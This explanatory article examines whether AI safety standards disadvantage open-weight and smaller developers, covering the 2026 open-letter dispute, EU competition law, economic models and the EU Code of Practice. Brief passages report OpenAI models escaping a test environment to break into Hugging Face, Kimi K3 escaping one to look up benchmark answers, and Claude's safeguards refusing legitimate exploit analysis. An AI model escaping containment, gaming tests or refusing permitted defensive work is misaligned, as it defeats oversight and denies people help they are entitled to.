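# Do AI safety standards shut out open-weight and smaller developers?

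## What is the claim, and which standards does it concern?

AI safety standards are written requirements for limiting the harm that AI models can do, ranging from a company's own rules to acts of parliament. Critics have long suspected the companies with the most capable models of promoting such standards partly to hold back competitors, and in July 2026 the dispute became public. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, urged the US government not to restrict models that anyone can download and run. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not. Its critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to defend its business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that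 the company had never sought a ban and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

In full, the critics' claim is that the leading labs (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) write safety standards, or press governments for them, because the standards will burden rivals more than themselves. The claim also holds that developers who publish their models, or who have little money, then struggle to compete, that the public gets too little extra safety in return, and that competition law forbids the arrangement. Few critics assert all of this at once. Sacks's version, as Axios summarised it in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, is that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning that public rules favour the firms they are supposed to govern. His version is mostly about what the rules would do and leaves out competition law.

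The claim has four parts:

- Motive: the leading labs want these standards for their own gain.
- Effect: the standards harm rivals.
- Justification: safety does not warrant that harm.
- Legality: competition law forbids the standards, or the way companies agreed on them or imposed them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, in a reply that Anthropic published on its website, Amodei conceded that barring US businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but added that this "has never been my goal". If he is sincere, such a ban would have that effect without the motive. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt charges in the rest of his headline for *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company just wants to ban everything that makes those models good. His objection is about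 effect, so it would hold even if Amodei were sincere.

A lab could also want a standard to shut out smaller developers without the standard having that effect. Amodei mentioned, with approval, industry proposals for testing that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Even if a lab backed such an exemption for cynical reasons, start-ups might never face the testing requirements.

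A standard that harms a rival can also be justified. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences take years to build. A test that kept such a model off the market would shut out its developer, and many people would think that right. It is unclear how often real requirements shut out developers for this kind of reason.

People most often confuse legality with the other parts of the claim. Under EU law, a company with good intentions can still break the competition rules, because a breach does not require intent. But companies don't break those rules merely by obeying a statute, even a needless and harmful one that a legislature passed at a lab's urging. A leaked memo about crushing open-source rivals would be strong evidence of motive, but it would not show that any start-up lost a customer. Figures on compliance costs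 can be evidence of the effect on start-ups, but they would not show motive.

### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, users send queries to the developer's service or a licensed host and never receive the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, whose developers also disclose information about the training data and the code. Because an open-source release includes the weights, a standard that affects open-weight models also affects open-source ones.

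The two camps overlap. OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models but also has an open one, whereas Anthropic, as Masnick noted, has so far released none. Some open-weight developers are large, such as Nvidia. In this claim, a smaller developer is a company, university or volunteer group that builds or adapts models with far less revenue and computing power than the leading labs. Some of these publish weights themselves, and many others build on weights that someone else has published.

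Safety standards allegedly shut out two groups, open-weight developers and smaller developers, and a standard can affect the second group through its effect on the first. A start-up may be exempt from a law and still lose the model its product is built on because the company that made the model has stopped publishing. That company will often be Chinese. Chinese labs are now the worldwide default for open weights, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), and developers who want a model they can modify and run themselves increasingly start with Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

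The first reason to build on open weights is cost. Microsoft and the other signers of the letter argue that a start-up or a university can work from an advanced model without training one from scratch or paying top prices for every routine task. It can also keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to a narrow job and avoid being locked in to a supplier. Brookings adds some practical points. A model on a local device avoids the delay of contacting a data centre, which matters in a vehicle or a rescue drone, and it keeps working when the connection fails. Outsiders can also build and sell their own "harness", the software that fits a model to a particular use, whereas the provider of a closed model will build only a few. The signers have interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run models, so it benefits when more people run them. But the cost argument does not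 depend on trusting Nvidia, and Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over them. It cannot withdraw the model or cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal. It also cannot reliably monitor what people do with the model or make anyone install a version with better safeguards. The two sides of the July dispute largely agree on these facts. Microsoft and its co-signers acknowledged that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signers expect scrutiny by many outsiders to make models safer, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more than defenders.

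The developer also gives up some income. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, so an open-weight company has to earn money in other ways, such as hosting the model or adapting it for individual customers. Brookings notes that investment in such companies is still far smaller than in OpenAI and Anthropic. They therefore have less money to pay for a costly new requirement, though how much the requirements cost in practice is a separate question.

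### The two EU competition rules

Two articles of the EU Treaty matter for the legal part of the claim. The first, Article 101, prohibits agreements between undertakings that restrict competition. An undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form or funding, so a non-profit lab that sells access to a model can be one. The article also covers decisions by trade associations and informal coordination, where competitors knowingly cooperate without having settled on terms. Some agreements that restrict competition are allowed because their benefits are large enough.

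Article 102 prohibits a company with a dominant position in a market from abusing that position, for example by excluding competitors, as the European Commission explains in *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. It can also apply to a few companies acting as one. Dominance itself is lawful, and the article does not apply to companies without it. The Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuse on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance, so older commentary on Article 102 may rely on the withdrawn guidance.

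Foreclosure, the harm common to both articles in disputes over standards, means shutting a competitor out of a market or making it much harder for that competitor to compete there. In its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), the European Commission gives two ways an agreement can do this. It can deny competitors an important input, or block an important route to the market. In AI, the input could plausibly be open weights that a start-up builds on, and the route could be a cloud company's catalogue of models.

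The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) list higher barriers to entry and limits on a competitor's growth among exclusionary effects, so a competitor need not go out of business to be excluded. This helps the critics, since open-weight developers are still releasing models. But it does not prove their case, because ordinary competition also makes it harder for rivals to enter and grow.

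### Who makes the standards, and how far they bind

"Safety standard" covers documents with very different authors and force. They fall into five kinds.

| Kind of standard | Who writes it | What happens to a developer that ignores it | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | One company, for itself | Nothing, unless it is that company's customer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
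| Agreement among labs | Several labs, or their association | Whatever the other parties can impose | Sharing of threat information in the Frontier Model Forum |
| Government-backed code | Experts, companies and others in a public process | It must show compliance with the law in another way | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | It loses a presumption that it complies with the law | EN 18286:2026, on quality management |
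| Statute | Legislators | Enforcement by a public authority | The EU's AI Act |

A company's safety policy binds only that company. Anthropic's, for example, sets out the safeguards it intends to apply as its models grow more capable. Because such a policy involves no agreement with a competitor, only Article 102 could apply, and only if the company is dominant. The policy can still affect outsiders who depend on the company's models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's staff first used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the attack, but its safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an exploit like launching one. The staff finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model.

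Article 101 covers agreements among competing labs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This is very different from agreeing on who may release what, but competitors who regularly discuss safety can end up discussing products. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two US senators from different parties, Banks and Schiff, backed a bill that would shield labs from antitrust law when they tell each other about threats, though not much beyond that. A US exemption would not change EU law.

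The Code of Practice is harder to classify. Independent experts drafted it with many interested parties, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signing is optional. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signers can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. The 
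signatories listed in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include all three leading labs and much smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Pleias and the open-weight developer Mistral. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that restrict competition by agreement are still liable under Article 101 of EU competition law, even if a public authority urged them to cooperate.

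EN 18286 shows how a voluntary document can acquire legal weight. It is the first standard in support of the AI Act, and the European standards bodies published it in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) notes that a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard covers how organisations manage the quality of high-risk AI systems, not whether anyone may publish weights, so it is less useful as an example of standards shutting out open-weight or smaller developers. Competition law applies to the European standards bodies insofar as they act as undertakings or associations of undertakings, so whether it applies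 to a given standard can depend on the role in which the body was acting.

Companies have the least exposure under competition law when a statute sets the standard. Articles 101 and 102 concern what companies choose to do, so neither applies where legislation dictates their conduct and leaves no room for competition. Much of the July 2026 quarrel was about what Washington should forbid or require, so the critics' loudest complaint concerns the kind of standard that competition law reaches least. Most statutes do leave some room, however. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, including by recalling a model, began a year later. The Act lets developers choose how to show that they comply, and companies remain responsible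 for what they agree among themselves, or impose on others, in making that choice.

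## How can a safety standard hurt the rivals of those who wrote it?

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors enough more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large company loses money from the first day and gains only if a competitor gives up. By contrast, a competitor whose costs have risen cuts back at once, so the large company can immediately raise its price or sell more, even if nobody ever leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman thought one way to raise rivals' costs was a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company behind it.

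The economist Oliver Williamson argued that an industry-wide wage agreement in American coal mining raised costs more for small producers, who relied on labour, than for large ones, who relied on machines. Critics of AI safety standards have a similar concern, that the same rule for every developer would burden some much more than others.

### When does it pay?

Salop and Scheffman's model has one large company and many small ones. The small companies take the market price as given and produce until an extra unit costs them as much as it earns. The large company serves the remaining buyers. Its profit is its price minus its average cost, multiplied by the number of units it sells. If a new standard comes in and the company keeps its output the same, its profit changes by:

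(rise in price − rise in its own cost per unit) × units sold

So the standard raises the company's profit if the price goes up by more than the company's cost per unit does. The company can usually raise its profit further by adjusting its output.

The price goes up because rivals with higher costs supply less at the old price. It keeps rising until buyers have given up some purchases and rivals have restored some of their supply. Suppose that for each increase of 1 in the price, rivals supply *s* more units and buyers want *d* fewer. Then:

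rise in price = rise in rivals' cost per extra unit × *s* / (*s* + *d*)

If buyers have no alternative, *d* is small and the price rises by nearly as much as the rivals' costs. If buyers can easily do without the product, the price barely rises and the large company has raised its own costs without gaining anything.

A standard that is profitable for the firms that wrote it isn't always bad for everyone else. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, list lobbying for regulation among the ways to raise rivals' costs, but they show that price, rivals' output and overall welfare can each rise or fall. Welfare may rise, for example, if production shifts from an inefficient rival to a cheaper one. Their earlier paper adds that buyers can benefit despite a higher price if the change makes the product worth more to them, which is roughly what supporters of safety standards would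 argue.

In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) turned the theory into a two-step test for courts. A court first asks whether a company's conduct has unavoidably and significantly raised its competitors' costs, and if so, whether the company can now charge more than the competitive price. They expected few complaints to pass both steps. Sometimes the extra cost is trivial, as when a $1 input doubles in price but the other inputs cost $1,000. In other cases, competitors that escaped the cost increase expand, or newcomers enter, and prices stay where they were. Prices won't be held down this way if these companies can't grow, or if so few remain that they prefer to raise prices together. Krattenmaker and Salop were writing about contracts with suppliers, but the same test works for a standard.

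The second step is a problem for some of the critics. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the compliance costs of AI rules will fall hardest on smaller companies and newcomers, letting established companies gain market share or raise prices. But it also describes a market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. If a standard drove out only start-ups, those companies would still compete with each other. To give the leading labs much power over prices, a standard would have to hold back the close followers too, including those that publish weights.

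### Two worked examples

All the numbers here are invented. In the first example, a standard requires an audit and paperwork that cost every developer, large or small, €2 million a year.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | €20 billion | €2 million | 0.01% |
| Mid-sized company | €200 million | €2 million | 1% |
| Start-up | €5 million | €2 million | 40% |

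Relative to revenue, the audit costs the start-up 4,000 times as much as it costs the lab. The lab gains from this only if the audit makes a competitor leave the market or stay out of it. The audit costs the same however many queries a developer answers, so it gives nobody a direct reason to charge more per query.

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can profit from backing a rule even when the rule costs it as much as its rivals. Suppose two companies each earn €4 million a year before fixed costs of €1 million, and either would earn €9 million before fixed costs if it were alone. A standard then adds €3 million to each company's fixed costs. If both stay, neither makes a profit. If one leaves, the other's profit rises from €3 million to €5 million (9 − 4). The remaining company would still gain if the standard added just under €5 million to its own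 costs and only €3 million to its rival's.

Hviid and Olczak argue that the company that pushed for the standard wouldn't be the one to leave, because pushing for it would make no sense for a company that planned to go. The rival should therefore expect it to stay. This seems plausible for two companies that understand each other's position, but less so in a crowded market where nobody knows who will give up first.

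In the second example, the standard raises the cost of every unit, say by requiring a safety filter on each query. The leading lab built its own filter and pays 1 more per unit. Its rivals have to buy one and pay 4 more. The lab sells 100 units and its rivals sell 60. Each time the price rises by 1, the rivals supply 10 more units and buyers want 10 fewer.

At the old price, the rivals would now supply 40 fewer units. Each increase of 1 in the price reduces that shortage by 20 units, so the price rises by 2. The lab collects 2 more per unit and pays 1 more, so it earns 100 more in total. The rivals collect 2 more per unit and pay 4 more, so they earn 2 less on each unit they still sell, and their sales fall from 60 to 40. Buyers pay more and get 140 units instead of 160.

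Now suppose buyers have a decent alternative and want 30 fewer units for each increase of 1 in the price. The price then rises by only 1, and the lab gains nothing. If the filter had also cost the lab 3 per unit, supporting the standard would have left it worse off.

### Developers that give their weights away

A developer that publishes its weights for free doesn't fit either example very well. It has no model sales to spread a fixed cost over, and no price it could raise to cover part of a per-unit cost. Suppose a release brings in €1 million through hosting and custom work, but compliance costs €2 million. A company that sells access might raise its price or accept a thinner margin for a while. The open-weight developer will probably keep the weights to itself or stop building models, unless its owner has other reasons to publish, such as selling chips, and is willing to cover the loss.

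The leading labs could then gain even though the developer never took a paying customer from them directly. A free model limits what the labs can charge because it gives buyers an alternative. Without it, *d* in the price formula gets smaller. Start-ups that built on the free model would also have to pay for a replacement.

However, a standard can stop only future releases. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that is already out, so it keeps competing until it is out of date. The harm would therefore build up gradually, and someone studying the market in the first few months might miss it.

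### Four routes to harm

A standard can hurt a rival through fixed costs, technical incompatibility, denial of access or certification, or delay. Each of these can also fail.

Fixed costs such as audits and legal staff hurt small developers most when they are the same for everyone, and do them little damage when the leaders bear most of the costs. A compute threshold shifts these costs toward the leaders by applying duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Pressure on the leaders can even help newcomers. In *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt model an established company that has to keep its safety failures below a limit. They find that a tighter limit makes the company's AI model worse at its main task, which makes it easier for a newcomer under less scrutiny to compete.

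High entry costs can also make an established developer more open. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Xu, Wang, Chen and Xie study a developer that decides how open to be while a potential competitor considers entering the market. If entry costs enough, the competitor can't make a profit even if the developer opens up completely, so openness is no longer risky. A costly standard could therefore keep newcomers out and still leave users with open models from the established developer.

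A standard can make rivals' products technically incompatible by requiring a method that suits one company's product. It might require safety records in a format that only the leading labs' software produces, or controls that work only if the developer hosts the model, which some open-weight developers could not provide however much they spent. This problem does not arise if the standard sets a result and lets developers choose how to reach it. A free tool that converts records to the required format would also remove that barrier.

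Denying rivals access works best when they have no practical alternative. Krattenmaker and Salop's example is the Terminal Railroad case of 1912, in which a group of railways controlled the only rail bridges across the Mississippi at St. Louis. Other railways had to accept worse terms or build their own crossing. The AI equivalent might be a cloud catalogue that lists only certified models, or a testing body that the leading labs control.

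A shortage of approved testers could also hurt rivals. If the labs reserved most of the testers' time, everyone else would pay more for what was left. But an exclusive deal doesn't always leave less for competitors, which Krattenmaker and Salop point out is often overlooked. A company that signs an exclusive deal with one supplier also stops buying from the others, so its competitors may have just as much available as before. To raise rivals' costs, the labs would have to reserve more testing than they use or tie up the cheapest testers, and new testers would have to be slow to appear.

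Certification can shut out a competitor even when it does little for safety. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a buyer that adopts an AI system only if outsiders can check it to some required degree. The seller does just enough to meet this requirement. In their worked example, where the buyer would find it hard to switch, the seller's effort to reduce harm is 0.23, while the best level for society is 0.6. Their model has no competing sellers, but it seems clear that such a buyer would not buy from a safer rival without the certificate.

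On the other hand, a certificate may help an unknown start-up. A hospital that can't judge the safety of a model will tend to buy from a company it has heard of, but if it trusts the certificate, it can consider others. This only works if the start-up can afford the test and the tester treats everyone alike.

Delay hurts companies that are short of cash. A start-up that spends €500,000 a month (another invented number) needs €1.5 million to get through a three-month review, while a leading lab can keep selling its current model. The wait can also hurt an open-weight developer if its model is outdated by the time it comes out. But if only the most capable models have to wait, the delay hurts the leaders, and their followers can use the time to catch up. A review also does little harm if it can run alongside work the developer has to do anyway.

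### Two models of AI regulation

Most of this theory is decades old and isn't specific to AI. Two recent papers apply game theory to AI rules, assuming that each company picks its best move given what it expects the others to do.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a rule that favours open models, like the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act. One company builds a general model and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A specialist company then adapts it for a particular use. The regulator picks a threshold on the scale, and the developer pays a penalty if its model falls below it. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, but the specialist has to pay more of the cost of running it. The developer loses licence income and gains some reputation. Rearranging their result, the developer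 will open the model just enough to reach the threshold if:

penalty > threshold × (lost licence income + cost of preparing an open release − gain in reputation − saving on hosting)

If the penalty is too small, the developer keeps the model closed and pays it. All else equal, doubling the threshold doubles the penalty needed to get the developer to open the model. The penalty must also be larger for stronger models, because their developers would lose more licence income by opening them. If the penalty and threshold are both extreme, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

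When the penalty is large enough, the result depends on how good the model is. With a weak model, some rules leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves it a lot and there is more revenue to share. With a stronger model, the rule mostly moves income from the developer to the specialist.

This suggests that safety standards could reduce openness without banning it. Qiu and colleagues count safety risk management as part of the cost of preparing an open release. If a standard raises that cost, developers will stay closed unless the exemption for open models is worth more. But their model has only one developer and leaves out the risks of release, so we can use it to explain why a developer might stop publishing, but not to determine whether a leading lab would profit from that or whether the public would be safer.

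The second paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), does include competition. One provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The language model lowers the companies' costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as by giving customers bad legal advice. More safety training makes accidents rarer. The provider decides how much to spend on this training, then bargains with each company over fees. The companies also do their own safety training and compete for customers.

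Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level never lowers total investment in safety. A minimum below what the companies would choose anyway changes nothing. A higher one makes them invest more and earn less, and a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or make the companies give up the model. By contrast, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that weak rules can make a model less safe if they apply only to the companies adapting it, while suitable rules for both the developer and those companies can make it safer and better. Tsoy attributes the difference to their paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

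Tsoy's model also contains the basic idea of raising rivals' costs. Each company's profit rises when its competitors' costs do, and rises more when their products are similar. Tsoy doesn't apply this to lobbying, but the model implies a simple condition for two companies. Let γ measure how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A standard raises a company's profit only if its own cost per unit rises by less than γ/2 times the increase in its rival's. Even with nearly identical products, the rival's cost has to rise by more than twice as much as the company's own. In the filter example, where the company's cost rises by 1 and its rival's by 4, the standard would raise the company's profit only if γ were above 0.5.

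The model has important limits here. In the main analysis, the competing companies are all alike, so a rule can't hurt small ones more than large ones. The model also has only one provider, perfect enforcement, and accidents that are ordinary mistakes rather than catastrophes.

In an appendix, Tsoy adds an open-weight model that the companies could use instead of the provider's. This option lets them bargain for lower fees but doesn't change the amount invested in the provider's model. If they switched to the open model, they would spend at least as much on safety themselves, but total safety investment would generally be lower because they would no longer benefit from the provider's spending. So in Tsoy's analysis, a provider has a financial reason to want open-weight models gone, and could also truthfully say that total safety investment usually falls when its customers switch to them.

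## Which safety requirements are hard to meet once weights are public?

Few current safety standards directly require anything that only a hosted service can do. Before release, an open-weight developer has as much control over its model as a closed developer, so it can run tests, write reports and guard the weights. Requirements become harder to meet after release, when other people have copies.

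The most detailed requirements are in the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. EU law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The chapter can also apply to models given away for free, because the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models count a free download as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity.

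The verdicts below apply to copies that other people run on their own machines. A developer that also hosts its model can do everything with the hosted version that a closed developer can.

| Requirement | Verdict for an open-weight developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can be met | The developer still controls the model, though it must also test what others could turn it into |
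| Published risk reports | Can be met | Writing a report does not depend on how people get the model |
| Protecting weights from theft | Can be met | Under the Code, the duty ends when the developer publishes the weights |
| Incident reporting | Can be met in part | The developer can report what it hears about, but has no logs |
| Monitoring of use | Can be met in part | The developer can follow public reports and forums, but not private use |
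| Updating safeguards | Can be met in part | The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it |
| Screening of users | Cannot be met | Anyone who has the weights can pass them on |
| Withdrawing a model | Cannot be met | Copies keep working after the developer takes down its own |

### Duties before release

Companies that sign the Code must test their models with state-of-the-art methods and, in most cases, have them tested independently too. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. An open-weight developer can arrange all of this. The Chinese lab Moonshot, for example, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested the model's hacking skills and described the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi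 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The 11 days between launch and the planned release of the weights were well short of 20 business days, but nothing about open weights prevented a longer wait.

Passing the tests may be harder than running them. The Code requires testers to be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and to check whether its safeguards withstand attack, including attempts to retrain the model. A closed developer can rely partly on filters that run on its own servers. Users can remove safeguards from public weights, so an open-weight developer has to show that the model is acceptable even if some of them do. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in the Kimi K3 tests, the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models used for comparison. The public versions of those models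 have these safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

A signer can skip outside testing if it searches properly and finds no qualified tester, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second exception could help a developer that builds on someone else's open weights, but the conditions are strict. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. A strong recent model therefore doesn't qualify if its developer never filed a report, however thoroughly outsiders have studied it. The older models that qualify without a report become less useful as references each year, because the new model must not score noticeably higher than its reference. The signer also needs enough information about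 the reference model, and having the weights may not be enough.

Risk reports cause fewer problems. Signers send the AI Office a full report by the time they release a model, and publish a summary if necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. Publishing weights makes one related duty easier. After release, signers must give independent researchers free access to the model. Samwald and colleagues accept a public download as meeting this duty, while a closed developer has to set up special access. Open-weight developers still have to provide the version with the fewest safeguards, if they have one, and may not want to publish it.

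The Code's rules on theft favour open-weight developers more clearly. Signers must encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of every copy and check the backgrounds of staff who can reach them, or achieve the same protection in other ways. These duties stop once the weights are public. They also don't apply to any model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download. This exemption covers closed models too, so each strong open release frees developers of weaker models from security work that the leading labs must still do. However, the clause gives no method for comparing models with different strengths, such as one that is better at coding and another that is better at biology.

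### Duties after release

Signers of the Code have to file a first report on a serious incident within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the report only has to cover what the developer knows. An open-weight developer can therefore formally comply even if it hears about far fewer incidents. Its reports may also be less complete. They are supposed to include an analysis of the cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. A hosted service may have these inputs in its logs, but an open-weight developer has to get them from the user, the victim or the police.

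Whether open-weight developers can meet a monitoring requirement depends heavily on how the standard defines monitoring. The Code lists eleven methods as examples, which signers must consider but don't all have to use. Most of them work for open weights, such as collecting feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If a standard required a record of every query, no open-weight developer could comply, and many legitimate users would not want such a record kept. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that people use open weights for classified or legally privileged material because the data cannot leave their machines.

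Someone other than the developer could do part of the monitoring. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes building controls into chips to verify how people train and run models. Older chips would lack these controls, and Gomes thinks the system would probably need an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. An open-weight developer could not cite such a system today to meet a monitoring requirement.

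A developer can ask for identification before a download, but the first person to pass the check can share the weights with everyone else. A developer can also attach a licence, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the terms as restrictive. A licence may influence companies that worry about being sued, but it won't stop criminals from using the model. The Code mentions vetting users only as one possible safeguard, so a signer does not break it simply by letting anyone download a model.

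Updates have a similar weakness. Users who want a better model will often move to a newer version and get its improved safeguards. But the people the developer most needs to reach, those who want to misuse the model, have good reason to keep the old version.

The Code's withdrawal rule is the most awkward for open-weight developers. If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, signers must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". An open-weight developer can take down its own copy and ask other hosts to do the same, but this doesn't affect copies people have already saved. Some problems come to light only after release. In August 2026, after Kimi K3's weights were public, the model escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The developer of a closed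 model could have changed it for every user.

Open release does not in itself breach the Code. Signers may go ahead if they find the risks acceptable and take steps to keep them so, with a safety margin in case people get around the safeguards. An open-weight developer has to get this decision right the first time. A lenient regulator might accept that the developer can do no more than take down the official copy, while a strict one might conclude that developers should never publish weights they could foreseeably need to recall. The text seems to allow either reading, and the difference matters a lot for the most capable open models.

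An outsider may struggle to find out which reading prevails. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue now that it has enforcement powers. A cautious developer might keep its weights private only because it doesn't know what the office would demand.

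### California's shutdown clause

In 2024, Californians debated a similar duty in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open models worried that only closed developers could do this. A June amendment excluded models released under a licence that the developer grants to everyone. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already said that the duty would apply only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

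The final text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model and the operation of any copies or derivatives "controlled by a developer". An open-weight developer would therefore not have had to shut down copies or derivatives controlled by others. In August, after the amendment, a critic quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still argued that developers would have to halt every derivative of their models, including those that other people had downloaded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the scope of this "kill switch" among the points that opponents got wrong.

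The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's resources. This might have stopped a very large user, but not someone running a downloaded model on a private server.

Other parts of the bill were harder on open weights than the shutdown clause, which some critics concentrated on. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent their models and derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Unlike the shutdown clause, this duty was not limited to derivatives under the developer's control. The required tests also had to consider how others might modify the model, and the developer could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. So a developer could have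 met the shutdown duty in full and still been unable to publish the weights of a model that others could easily make dangerous.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Most people who modify an open-weight model have no duties under the EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, calls this an indicative criterion, so it may not settle every case.

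Many developers who modify a model won't know how much computing power it took to train the original. If they can't estimate it, they use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a start-up uses 10²¹ to adapt it for legal work (both numbers are invented). The start-up would have to use more than 10,000 times as much computing power to become a provider. Even then, its duties would cover only the modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This threshold does not apply to the original company. Any further training it does counts as part of the same model, and its existing duties continue.

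This helps smaller developers, who can adapt open weights without taking on the duties of the company that made them. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. Gomes points out that removing safeguards, the modification that matters most for safety, takes very little computing power and so falls far below the threshold. Under other laws, businesses that deploy a modified model may still be liable for a defective product, and anyone who uses one to commit a crime is responsible for the crime.

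The original developer has to plan for changes that strangers will make to its model, because those strangers usually have no provider duties of their own. A closed developer can limit this problem by controlling who may retrain its model and how. The EU rules therefore ease the burden on companies that build on open-weight models and increase it for companies that publish the most capable ones.

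### Safeguards that developers can build in before release

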